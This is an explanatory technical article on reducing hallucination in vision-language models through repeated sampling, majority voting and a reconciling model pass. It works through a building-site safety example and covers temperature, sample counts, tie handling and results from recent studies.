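# Repeated sampling and a reconciling pass as a remedy for hallucination in vision-language models

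## Why vision-language models hallucinate and what repeated sampling is meant to fix

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, answer questions about charts and medical scans, and label large collections of images. The answers are fluent and often right, but some of what a VLM writes is not in the image, which researchers call hallucination. A VLM can also describe the same image differently each time someone asks. One common remedy for hallucination makes use of this variation. People ask the model several times, compare the answers and keep what they have in common, often using a final model call to merge them into one description or label.

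Suppose a site manager asks a VLM five times to describe a photograph of a building site. All five descriptions mention a scaffold and a worker on it wearing a helmet and a safety harness. One also mentions a ladder that is not in the photograph. None mentions that the harness is visibly unclipped and so would not stop a fall. Comparing the descriptions can expose the false ladder, because the other four leave it out, but it cannot expose the missing detail about the harness, because all five leave that out.

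### From pixels to words

The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a typical VLM into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects the two. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that comes to reflect the patch and its surroundings. The language model processes these vectors, called visual tokens, alongside the text tokens, which are the words and word pieces of the user's question.

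According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Google's open model Gemma 3 divides an 896 × 896 pixel image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which makes a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches. It then averages neighbouring patches down to a 16 × 16 grid, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens for the whole image. Each token covers an area of roughly 56 × 56 pixels. In a wide shot of a building site, a single token may have to represent a harness clip, part of a jacket and a length of scaffold tube. Other models use different grids, but they commonly lose some detail in this way.

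The language model then writes its answer from left to right. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the visual tokens, the prompt and everything it has written so far. The software picks one token, appends it and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer t₁, …, tₙ is therefore a product:

p(t₁, …, tₙ | image, prompt) = p(t₁ | image, prompt) × p(t₂ | image, prompt, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | image, prompt, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

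The image and the words already generated only shift the probabilities for the next word, and no step checks a word against the image once it has been chosen. If the model writes "ladder" when the image doesn't show one, that word becomes part of the input for every later word, and the model may go on to describe someone climbing it.

### What counts as a hallucination

*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines hallucination in text models as fluent output that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. It separates output that contradicts its source from output that adds something that cannot be confirmed from the source. When a VLM describes a picture, the picture is the source. If the description places a ladder in the image and the image shows none, the ladder is a hallucination, even if one might well stand just outside the frame.

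*Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2025) sorts the errors of VLMs into hallucinated objects, attributes and relations. *HalLoc* (2025), a paper on locating hallucinations word by word, defines these types more precisely. An object hallucination is an object that does not exist in the image. An attribute hallucination gives a single object a wrong property, including its position in the frame or what it is doing. A relation hallucination misstates how two objects stand to each other. *HalLoc* also adds a fourth type, a wrong description of the scene as a whole. The examples in *GLSim* (2025) are "a red car" for a blue car, and a cat "sitting on a table" when it is under the table. On the building site, the ladder is a hallucinated object, and a harness "clipped to the guardrail" would be a hallucinated relation. In one set of human-annotated errors, from *Contextualized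 Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026), objects made up 62%, attributes 20% and relations 15%.

Two tests of object hallucination recur throughout this literature. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, in which a model answers yes/no questions about whether a given object is in the image. Half of the questions are about objects that are absent. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR, which measures the share of objects mentioned in a caption that are absent from the image.

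CHAIR scores depend on how the prompt is worded. When Li and colleagues asked for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", the score of LLaVA, an early open VLM, rose from 10.5% to 18.8% on the same kind of images. CHAIR also counts only the objects a caption wrongly adds. Rohrbach and colleagues ignored omissions because captions are summaries and need not mention everything, which is reasonable for captions but less so for safety inspection. CHAIR would penalise the mention of the ladder if ladders were on its list of objects, but neither test would detect the error about the harness.

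### Where the errors come from

Vision-language models hallucinate partly because they tend to write words that are common or expected, even when the image doesn't support them. Rohrbach and colleagues give the example of a captioning system that wrote "a plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for an image without a fork. A model that predicted objects from the image alone proposed bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while a model that predicted the next word from the preceding words alone ranked "fork" first. Among the captioning systems they tested, those that hallucinated more also made errors that were more like the language model's predictions. Li and colleagues found that about half of the objects invented by four vision-language models from 2023 were among the ten most frequent objects in MSCOCO, the image collection behind much of the models' training data. Han and colleagues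 add that web-scale training data contain noisy and subjective descriptions. These measurements come from old and mostly small models, so the exact shares may not hold for current ones.

A habit like this can override visual information the model has. Han and colleagues describe a LLaVA caption that mentioned a potted plant on a living-room floor where there was none. When they asked the same model whether there was a potted plant in the image, it answered no. They then checked by hand 100 short questions drawn from the captions of LLaVA-v1.5-7B. The model's "no" answers were correct 94% of the time for objects, 80% for attributes and 77% for relations. Repeated sampling looks most promising in such cases, because an object that the image barely supports may not appear in every caption.

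A model can also recognise what is in a picture and still answer a question about it wrongly. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, separate these errors from failures of recognition. They tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on photographs of celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals, with questions that need outside knowledge. A model passed the recognition check if it answered yes to the true name of the pictured thing and no to three false ones. If it passed but got the question wrong, the researchers asked again with the name in the question. They took a correct answer to mean that the model had the fact but had not retrieved it from the picture, and a second wrong answer to mean that the fact was missing.

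On the plant and animal questions, unrecognised subjects accounted for 6.4% to 26.4% of cases, depending on the model, and missing facts for 50.7% to 63.8%. The questions were chosen to require knowledge, so these shares probably overstate the role of knowledge in plain description. The same distinction still applies there. A model may fail to pick out the loose clip on the worker's harness, or it may describe the clip correctly but lack the rule that a loose clip means no fall protection. A closer crop could help with the first failure and a written rule with the second, but asking the same question again provides neither.

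Vision-language models, including recent ones, can also misreport what they have correctly identified in an image. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) gave GPT-6.1 a synthetic scene with 173 shapes. The model listed all 173 correctly, but in the same response it gave counts that add up to 188. Any remedy that ends with a model summarising several answers has to account for this kind of error.

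### Temperature

The five descriptions of the building site differ because the software picks each token partly at random. The language model gives every candidate token i a score zᵢ, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature, T, is the number by which the software divides the scores first:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose that only three words are possible, with scores 2, 1 and 0.

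| Temperature | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| T = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero, so by convention the software always takes the word with the highest score, which is also the formula's limit as T approaches zero. If "ladder" is the second word in the table, it appears in about a quarter of the samples at T = 1, in about one in nine at T = 0.5, and in none at T = 0. But if "ladder" has the highest score, it appears in every sample at T = 0. A low temperature makes answers more uniform, but it makes them more accurate only if the highest-scoring word is right.

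In practice, a model can still answer the same request differently from one run to the next. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) reports five runs of an identical request to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy averaged 73.0% and differed by 7 percentage points between the best and worst runs. The paper explains that reasoning models sample an internal chain of intermediate text before they answer, so the verdict can change even at temperature zero.

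### Errors that vary and errors that recur

Some errors, like the ladder, appear in one sample and vanish in the next, while others appear in every sample. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) study text-only models and call an error self-consistent if the answer at temperature zero is wrong and all the samples drawn at a higher temperature have the same meaning. They call all other errors inconsistent.

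The softmax formula shows how an error can persist across repeated samples. Suppose the manager asks for a label, "clipped" or "unclipped", and the model gives the wrong label a score of 4 and the right one a score of 0. At T = 1, the wrong label has a probability of 0.98, so five samples will all be wrong about 91% of the time. Drawing fifty samples instead of five would not help much, because more samples give a better estimate of the model's own probabilities, which in this case favor the wrong label.

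The difference between recurring and varying errors is one of degree. An error that appears in four of five samples varies, but a vote among the five would still keep it. Whether an error counts as recurring also depends on the number of samples, since an error that appears in all five may be absent from a sixth.

Recurring errors are common enough in current models to matter. Shi and colleagues tested GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 and found that 76% to 99% of the objects missed on their detection images stayed missing in every repeated call. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tests whether models can follow a coloured path through an image. When two runs both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence of colours in 41.7% to 74.3% of cases. So many sequences are possible that two runs would rarely match by chance. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that repetition works well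 for removing false entries that do not recur.

### The procedure in outline

Drawing several samples and keeping what they agree on goes by the name of self-consistency. With a final merging step, the whole procedure looks like this:

1. Send the same image and prompt to the VLM N times at a temperature above zero. Each complete answer is a sample.
2. Take the label from each sample, or split its description into claims. A claim is a single statement that someone can check alone, such as "the worker wears a helmet".
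3. Reconcile the samples. For labels, a majority vote takes the most frequent one, even if it has less than half the votes. For descriptions, a final model call at temperature zero reads all the samples and writes one answer. This is the reconciling pass.
4. Output the answer together with its agreement rate, the share of samples that gave the most frequent answer.

The number of samples and the temperature vary. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses ten samples at temperature 0.8 for self-consistency and four candidates at the same temperature for self-aggregation, a related method. It uses temperature zero for the methods that do not need varied answers.

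Some practitioners call the reconciling pass a "meta-review", a term from scientific peer review, where an editor or area chair weighs several reviews of a paper and writes a summary judgment. The *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* of ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to computational linguistics conferences, define a complete process as three reviews and one meta-review. In the blog post *Meta-Reviewing for ACL-ARR (EMNLP)*, an area chair explains that when the reviews are clear and generally agree, "I typically don't even read the paper". A reconciling pass that receives only the sampled texts similarly judges them without seeing the image. A designer can also send it the image, which gives the model another chance to notice what the samples left out, though the same model may miss the same things again.

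On the building-site photograph, the extraction step finds the ladder in one description out of five. If the reconciling pass follows the majority, it leaves the ladder out, and "no ladder" has an agreement rate of 0.8. By contrast, all five descriptions mention the harness, and none mentions a fault. If the manager wants a label for fall protection, all five samples point to "in place", with an agreement rate of 1.0.

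## Drawing the samples: temperature, number and variety

Someone has to choose a temperature and a number of samples before the first call. The site manager asked for five descriptions, but nothing about the photograph makes five the right number. The best temperature depends on the model and the question.

### Choosing a temperature

At temperatures close to zero, the samples are nearly identical, so generating five descriptions takes five times as much compute as generating one and adds almost no information. At high temperatures, the software often picks words to which the model assigns a low probability, and some of these are hallucinations that would not have appeared at temperature zero.

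High temperatures do this much damage because the vocabulary is so large. Suppose one word fits the image and has a score of 5, while fifty words that don't fit have a score of 0 each. The softmax formula gives the fifty a combined probability of 0.2% at T = 0.5, 25% at T = 1 and 64% at T = 1.5. Many systems therefore cut off the least likely words. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, draws only from the smallest group of top-ranked words whose probabilities add up to a set share, such as 0.9. In this example, that would keep only the fitting word at T = 0.5, but also about thirty of the others at T = 1.

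*Generate, but Verify* (Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) tested existing methods for reducing hallucination on LLaVA-v1.5-7B at different temperatures. At higher temperatures, captions contained more hallucinations, as measured by CHAIR, and had lower coverage, which is the share of the objects in the image that a caption mentions. These scores are for single captions. A merged caption can still be better than its samples if the added errors differ from one sample to the next.

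Wu and colleagues' method, REVERSE, raises the temperature only where the model's confidence appears low. They trained the model to mark each phrase as confident or unconfident. When the probability of the "unconfident" marker passes a threshold, the software returns to the last confident phrase and tries again, raising the temperature in small steps to at most 0.5 above its starting value. After ten failed attempts it goes back to the previous sentence boundary, and after fifty it stops and flags the problem. With this check in place, a higher temperature slightly reduced hallucination and improved coverage. At the standard settings, REVERSE lowered CHAIR from 7.8% to 6.0% on AMBER, a captioning benchmark, while coverage rose from 51.0% to 52.2%. With a threshold ten times lower, CHAIR fell to 4.0%, but coverage dropped to 26.9%. Plain repeated sampling has no such check during generation,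 so the reconciling pass has to handle all the errors that a high temperature introduces.

Yurdem, Catak and colleagues (2026), in *Logit-Level Uncertainty Quantification in Vision-Language Models for Histopathology Image Analysis*, measured how repeatability changes with temperature. They gave three medical VLMs 100 microscope images of tissue and three prompts of increasing difficulty. They ran each image and prompt pair 30 times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, for 99,000 answers per model. They compared pairs of runs by the scores the model gave to candidate words at each step, then rescaled the results within each model to between 0 and 1. The table shows the similarity between runs for two of the models.

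| Model and prompt | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.8 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VILA-M3-8B, basic cell description | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| VILA-M3-8B, diagnosis with grading | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-Med v1.5, basic cell description | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| LLaVA-Med v1.5, diagnosis with grading | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Similarity fell faster on the harder prompt, so the same temperature can produce near-copies for one question and widely scattered answers for another. The similarity values do not measure the share of answers that are identical. Two runs that report the same finding in different words also get a lower similarity, because after the first different word the model is continuing a different text.

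The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. For PRISM, a small pathology model, similarity on the basic prompt falls to 0.03 at T = 1 in the results by temperature, but is given as above 0.9 at every temperature in the text. The summary averages for the other two models don't match their results by temperature either. Yurdem and colleagues recommend a temperature of about 0.3 for VILA-M3, and 0.3 or less for LLaVA-Med on complex questions. They based this on repeatability and did not check whether the diagnoses were correct.

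For labels, the clearest figures come from text-only models. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025) had GPT-4 and GPT-4o label 2,530 messages to therapists for patterns of distorted thinking, with five runs per setting. They measured agreement between runs with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. When the temperature rose from 0.5 to 0.7, kappa fell from 0.78 to 0.71–0.73 for GPT-4, depending on the prompt, and from about 0.63 to about 0.53 for GPT-4o. Sharma and colleagues kept only labels that appeared in at least four of the five runs and set aside messages without a clear result. For GPT-4o, these made up 16% of the messages at 0.5 and 25% at 0.7.

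None of these studies gives a temperature that suits every task. A team with a few hundred images whose contents are known can try several temperatures and choose the one that gives the best reconciled answers. That temperature may be higher than the best one for single samples.

### How many samples

Adding samples helps less and less. Suppose the final answer keeps whatever appears in more than half of the samples. The table shows how often an error survives if the model makes it in 20% or 60% of its descriptions of an image.

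| Number of samples | Error made in 20% of samples | Error made in 60% of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 3 | 10% | 65% |
| 5 | 6% | 68% |
| 9 | 2% | 73% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 79% |

For the rarer error, going from one sample to five lowers the risk by 14 percentage points, but ten more samples lower it by only about 5 points. For the more common error, every additional sample makes the result worse.

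A small number of samples also gives only a rough agreement rate. If the model makes a claim in 80% of its descriptions, five samples will all contain it about a third of the time, giving an agreement rate of 1.0 instead of 0.8. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

More samples can also turn up details that the model rarely mentions. If 5% of its descriptions mention the unclipped harness, the chance that at least one sample mentions it is 23% with five samples and 54% with fifteen. A majority rule would delete that mention, so the extra samples are worth drawing only if the reconciling pass reports a warning that appears in just one sample.

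The cost grows in proportion to N. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If the image and prompt take 1,500 tokens and the description takes 300, one description costs 2.4 cents. Ten cost 24 cents, and a final pass that reads all ten along with the image adds about 5 cents. For 100,000 images, the total is about $29,000, compared with $2,400 for single descriptions, and neither figure includes the cost of the model's internal reasoning. The waiting time need not grow in proportion to N, because the sampling calls can run in parallel.

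More samples also make the final pass harder. If each description contains 20 claims, five samples give it 100 claims to compare and fifteen give it 300. It has to recognise that "a man in a hard hat" and "the worker wears a helmet" make the same claim about headgear, and then keep count. GPT-6.1 miscounted its own correct list of shapes in Shi and colleagues' test, so similar errors are likely here. At some point these errors may cancel out the benefit of extra samples.

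In practice, researchers draw a modest number of samples. Sharma and colleagues used five runs, a captioning system covered in the section on free-text descriptions uses ten, and the paper on HEDGE, a method for detecting hallucinations, recommends about 10 to 15.

### Independent draws with shared biases

Each sample starts from the same image and prompt, but the software makes new random choices each time. A false ladder in the first description does not make a ladder in the second more likely. In this sense the samples are independent draws from one distribution, so the figures in the table above can be calculated with simple probability.

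Across many images, however, errors cluster, because some images are hard for the model every time. Suppose a model is wrong in 1% of samples on nine images out of ten, and in 95% of samples on the tenth. Five samples would all be wrong on almost 8% of images, nearly all of them hard ones. If every image carried the average error rate of 10.4%, all five would be wrong on only about one image in 82,000. The samples come from the same weights, the same training data and the same view of the picture, so they lack the differences in training that might lead five people to make different mistakes on a hard image.

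Starting again does help with errors that grow out of earlier words. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that hallucinated objects tend to appear late in captions. In six open models, a rule based only on an object's position in the caption ranked an invented object as more suspect than a real one about 80% of the time. One explanation they offer is that the model infers new objects from those it has already named. A new sample discards the earlier words and whatever they suggested. But if nearly every description of the building site begins with the scaffold, and the scaffold suggests a ladder, new samples will keep including the ladder.

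### Variety from the question and the image

A designer can also vary the input. Chou, Chandhok and colleagues, in *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models*, reworded questions, restyled images and changed the mask that marks the object being asked about. They tested LLaVA-NeXT, an open VLM, at temperature zero, and counted two answers as consistent if a language model rated their meanings as similar enough. Answers were consistent in 49% of pairs across rewordings, 55% across image styles and 32% across masks. The variety depends heavily on the questions. On another question set, the same model's answers to reworded questions were consistent in 86% of pairs.

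Some of this variety is useless. One of Chou and colleagues' questions asks which part of a cow produces milk, and the answer is "udder". One rewording asked for the organ that secretes milk and is found only in female cows. The correct answer was still "udder", but the model answered "uterus". A rewording of a question about an athlete's clothing began "Can you identify the shirt", and the model answered "yes". Before counting votes, someone should check that all the rewordings call for the same form of answer.

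Changing the image can produce disagreement without producing the right answer. For a photograph of a dental office, the answers to four restyled copies were "barber shop" twice, "room" and "bathroom". Chou and colleagues go beyond voting by adjusting part of the model's weights for each question so that its answers to the variants converge. With restyled images, this raised consistency from 55% to 88%, but accuracy only from 17.6% to 19.0%. Four restyled images took 0.22 seconds to make and three rewordings took 0.51 seconds, compared with about 9 seconds for an answer.

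Cropping has a stronger rationale because it can give the model new information. Gemma 3 works with images of 896 × 896 pixels. Shrinking a photograph of 3,584 × 3,584 pixels to that size loses three quarters of the detail in each direction. A crop of 896 × 896 pixels around the worker keeps all the detail in that area, so the harness clip may become visible.

When samples describe different crops, the input to the reconciling pass must specify which part of the image each description covers. A description of the worker's upper body will not mention the ground below, and that omission is not evidence that the ground is clear. A tight crop can also cut off the guardrail or anchor point that shows whether the harness is attached.

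### Why temperature zero can still give different answers

Identical requests at temperature zero often get different answers, though in theory they should get the same one. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the same text prompt to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

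The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to such a large number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the order of additions, so how busy the server is can very slightly change the model's scores. If two words are almost tied, this can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

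Thinking Machines found that a server that receives the same set of requests produces the same results, so the differences in normal text generation do not come from processor cores finishing their work in an unpredictable order, as many engineers had thought. The researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, and all 1,000 answers became identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the rewritten calculations took 42 seconds to process 1,000 requests instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports similar tests by developers of the serving software SGLang. They counted up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials in normal mode and one in each test of their deterministic mode.

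These tests used text prompts, but a VLM generates words in the same way. A reconciling pass at temperature zero may therefore return a different label when repeated, most likely where two labels are nearly tied. Teams that need to reproduce a result can run an open model in a deterministic mode. Users of a commercial service usually cannot control how requests are batched, so they should save the samples, the final answer and the model version.

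### Models without a temperature setting

Some current models no longer let users choose a temperature. Anthropic tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k (which limits the choice to a fixed number of top-ranked words) when they call Claude Fable 5.2, and some values return an error. In 2025, Anthropic still let users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 set either temperature or top-p, but not both. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, lists the sampling settings as removed for Claude Sonnet 5. Rules differ between developers and between versions, so a procedure written for one model may fail on its successor.

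Repeated sampling still works with such models as long as their answers vary from call to call. The designer can count labels and calculate agreement rates as before, but can adjust how much the samples differ only by changing the prompt or the image. Agreement rates are also hard to compare between models, because their built-in randomness may differ.

Without a temperature setting, the reconciling pass can no longer be run at temperature zero. This hardly matters for fixed labels, since a few lines of code can count the votes and will always give the same result. For descriptions, however, the merged text is also sampled at random and can vary between runs. A team can run the final pass several times and look for differences, or merge the descriptions with an open model that still has a temperature setting.

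## Voting on fixed labels

When the answer is a label from a short fixed list, such as "clipped" or "unclipped", counting votes can replace the reconciling pass. This method comes from research on text-only models, where the votes were mostly on answers to school mathematics problems.

### Self-consistency in 2022

By early 2022, researchers had found that language models solve reasoning problems better if they write out their steps before the answer, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. Researchers usually generated one answer per problem at temperature zero. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, instead sampled 40 answers per problem at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, ignored the reasoning and kept the most frequent final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set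 of grade-school math problems, and from 85.2% to 88.7% on ARC-Challenge, a science test.

Voting added little where the model was weak. It raised the score of UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. On a task of joining the last letters of words, UL2 scored 0% with and without voting.

Wang and colleagues argued that voting works because many lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, while mistaken ones tend to end in different wrong answers. This explanation fits yes/no labels less well than problems whose answer could be any number, because every error on a yes/no label gives the same wrong answer.

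### What a vote estimates

The vote picks the label

â = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a]

where aᵢ is the label from sample i, and 1[aᵢ = a] equals 1 if that label is a and 0 otherwise. The sum is the number of votes for a.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, describe the vote as a Monte Carlo estimate, an estimate of probabilities by random sampling. As N grows, the vote shares approach the model's probabilities for the labels, so the vote settles on the model's most probable answer, even if that answer is wrong.

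The most probable label can differ from the answer at temperature zero. At temperature zero, the model picks the top-ranked word at each step and so follows a single chain of words. A label's total probability is the sum over all the chains that end in it. One very likely chain may lead to "clipped" while hundreds of less likely chains lead to "unclipped" and are together more probable, in which case a vote over many samples would favor "unclipped".

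If the model answers with one word and no reasoning, there is only one step and this advantage disappears. The softmax formula keeps the labels in the same order of probability at every temperature above zero, so unlimited votes on one-token labels return the same label as a single call at temperature zero, and five votes return a noisier version of that result. Anyone who wants voting to improve accuracy should therefore have the model describe the relevant part of the image, or reason about it, before it gives the label.

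When a model reasons before answering, temperature can change which answer wins the vote. Li and colleagues tested small open text models on mathematics and found that raising the temperature made single samples less accurate but votes over many samples more accurate, often with a peak near a temperature of 1. With fewer samples, the best temperature was lower. They also adjusted the temperature during sampling, lowering it when the top two answers were close and raising it when one was far ahead. For Qwen2.5-1.5B with 40 samples on MATH, a set of harder problems, this raised average accuracy across ten starting temperatures from 36.5% to 38.7%. Accuracy at the best starting temperature rose only from 40.8% to 41.0%, so the adjustment mainly helps when the starting temperature is poorly chosen.

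### When voting helps

For a yes/no label that each sample gets right with probability p, an odd number of votes N gives the right label with probability

Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k greater than N/2

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k samples are right. Five votes turn an accuracy of 0.7 into 0.84, but they turn 0.4 into 0.32. The dividing line is 0.5.

With more than two labels, the right one can win with a probability below 0.5, as long as no wrong label is more probable. Suppose the right label has a probability of 0.4 and three wrong ones have 0.2 each. Five votes, with ties broken at random, raise accuracy from 0.4 to 0.51, and accuracy approaches 1 as the number of votes grows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, makes the same point for a right answer with a probability of 0.3. It also says that accuracy rises steadily with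 the number of votes, but this may not hold when the model's most probable answer to some questions is wrong.

Real collections mix easy and hard images. For example, in a collection of 100 images with yes/no labels, each sample might be right with probability 0.9 on 80 of the images and 0.2 on the other 20.

| Votes per image | Easy images right (of 80) | Hard images right (of 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
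| 1 | 72.0 | 4.0 | 76.0 |
| 3 | 77.8 | 2.1 | 79.8 |
| 5 | 79.3 | 1.2 | 80.5 |
| 9 | 79.9 | 0.4 | 80.3 |
| 15 | 80.0 | 0.1 | 80.1 |
| Unlimited | 80.0 | 0 | 80.0 |

The first few votes correct most of the occasional errors on the easy images. Further votes gain almost nothing on those images, and they remove answers that were right by chance on the hard ones. As the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches the share of images on which the model's most frequent answer is right.

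Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, derive the best number of votes for such a mixture. If α is the share of easy questions and p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies on easy and hard ones, it is approximately

N* = 2 ln[ α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂)) ] / ln[ p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁)) ]

For the 100 images this gives 5.8, close to the best row of the table. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 high-school physics questions, accuracy likewise rose at first as votes were added, then fell. A team can look for such a peak by sampling many answers for each of a few hundred labelled images and scoring votes of different sizes.

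Voting can also raise average accuracy while making a right answer less likely on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples from two small text models for each of 198 graduate-level science questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but reduced the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions. For Llama-3-8B, the average rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, but voting hurt on 65.7% of the questions. The averages rose because a few questions gained a lot, up to 70 percentage points. The questions had four options, so guessing would score 25%, and both models started not far above that. Most image labels should be easier than these questions.

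In *VisConf*, Usman, Ayub and colleagues (2026) tested voting directly on vision-language models. They sampled 32 answers with reasoning at temperature 0.7 from three small open models, using three sets of image questions, many of which need mathematics or subject knowledge. The table gives average accuracy in percent for a plain vote.

| Model | One sample | 8 votes | 16 votes | 32 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
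| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 48.5 | 53.7 | 54.8 | 55.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 56.6 | 61.0 | 61.7 | 61.8 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 47.3 | 49.9 | 50.2 | 50.4 |

Eight votes produced most of the gain. Raising the number to 32 added about one point or less for two of the models and 1.4 points for the third.

A stronger model gained nothing from voting in a smaller test. Saluru (2026), in *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering*, ran Gemini 3.1 Pro three times at temperature zero on 172 questions about short videos. The runs still differed on 18% of the questions. Voting over the three runs scored 77.4%, compared with 78.5% for a single call. Saluru attributes this to misreadings that recur in two or three of the runs, such as counting the same person twice across two shots. The gap is only two questions, so it isn't good evidence that voting does harm, but the result suggests that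 voting over three such runs adds little.

### Ties and unusable answers

Voting software also must handle ties and answers that contain no usable label. *UVLM* (Perez and Fusco, 2026) describes a free tool that labels images with open vision-language models and can vote over two to five runs. The tool extracts a number, a category or a yes/no answer from each run, drops the runs where this fails, and takes the most frequent remaining value. It reports a consensus only if the agreement rate, calculated over all runs including the failed ones, is above 0.5.

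Suppose two of five runs label the harness "in place" and the other three produce no usable answer. The tool returns "in place" with an agreement rate of 0.4 and marks it as lacking consensus. If it calculated agreement over usable answers only, the same result would appear unanimous. Such failures can be common. When Perez and Fusco had the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3 version of LLaVA reason before answering, 10.9% of its runs produced no usable answer.

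Exact voting wastes information in numerical estimates, because 15, 16 and 17 metres count as three different answers. UVLM can therefore group values within a chosen percentage of each other.

The tool defaults to two runs, which can reveal a disagreement but not settle it. If the runs differ, each label has one vote and the agreement rate is 0.5. Breaking the tie at random gives a yes/no accuracy of p² + ½ × 2p(1 − p) = p, the same as one run. Similarly, four votes are no more accurate than three. An odd number of runs avoids ties for yes/no labels, but with three or more labels, five votes can still split 2–2–1.

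A fixed rule for ties can introduce a bias. Bahuguna's tests took the alphabetically first of the tied answers, which does little harm with shuffled multiple-choice letters. On the building site, it would choose "clipped" over "unclipped" in every tie. Drawing another sample or sending the image to a person is safer. A plain vote also gives missed hazards and false alarms equal weight. The section on safety covers voting rules that weight the two errors differently.

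Perez and Fusco benchmarked eight models, each with and without reasoning, on 120 photographs of French streets. They took three votes per question, but at temperature zero with a fixed random seed, so the runs probably differed little and the results do not show what voting adds. The results do show that a model can do worse than chance on a simple visual label. Four of the 16 set-ups were right less than half the time about whether the street had a sidewalk, and LLaVA 34B without reasoning was right on only 15.8% of the images. If samples at a higher temperature were wrong as often, voting would make most of these labels worse.

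### Giving some votes more weight

A plain vote counts a hesitant sample as much as a confident one. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proves that equal weights are optimal if all voters are equally accurate and their errors are independent given the right answer, and applies this to repeated samples from one model. For different models and a yes/no label, the best weight is ln(x / (1 − x)), where x is the model's accuracy. A model with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.2 and one with 70% gets 0.85, so one 90% model outvotes two 70% models but not three.

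The proof uses only each voter's overall accuracy. Weights can still help with repeated samples if some signal separates good samples from bad ones on the same image, but such a signal has been hard to find. Wang and colleagues weighted each answer by the average probability of its words. PaLM-540B scored 74.1% on GSM8K with these weights and 74.4% with equal weights. The scores were close because the probabilities were nearly the same for all samples.

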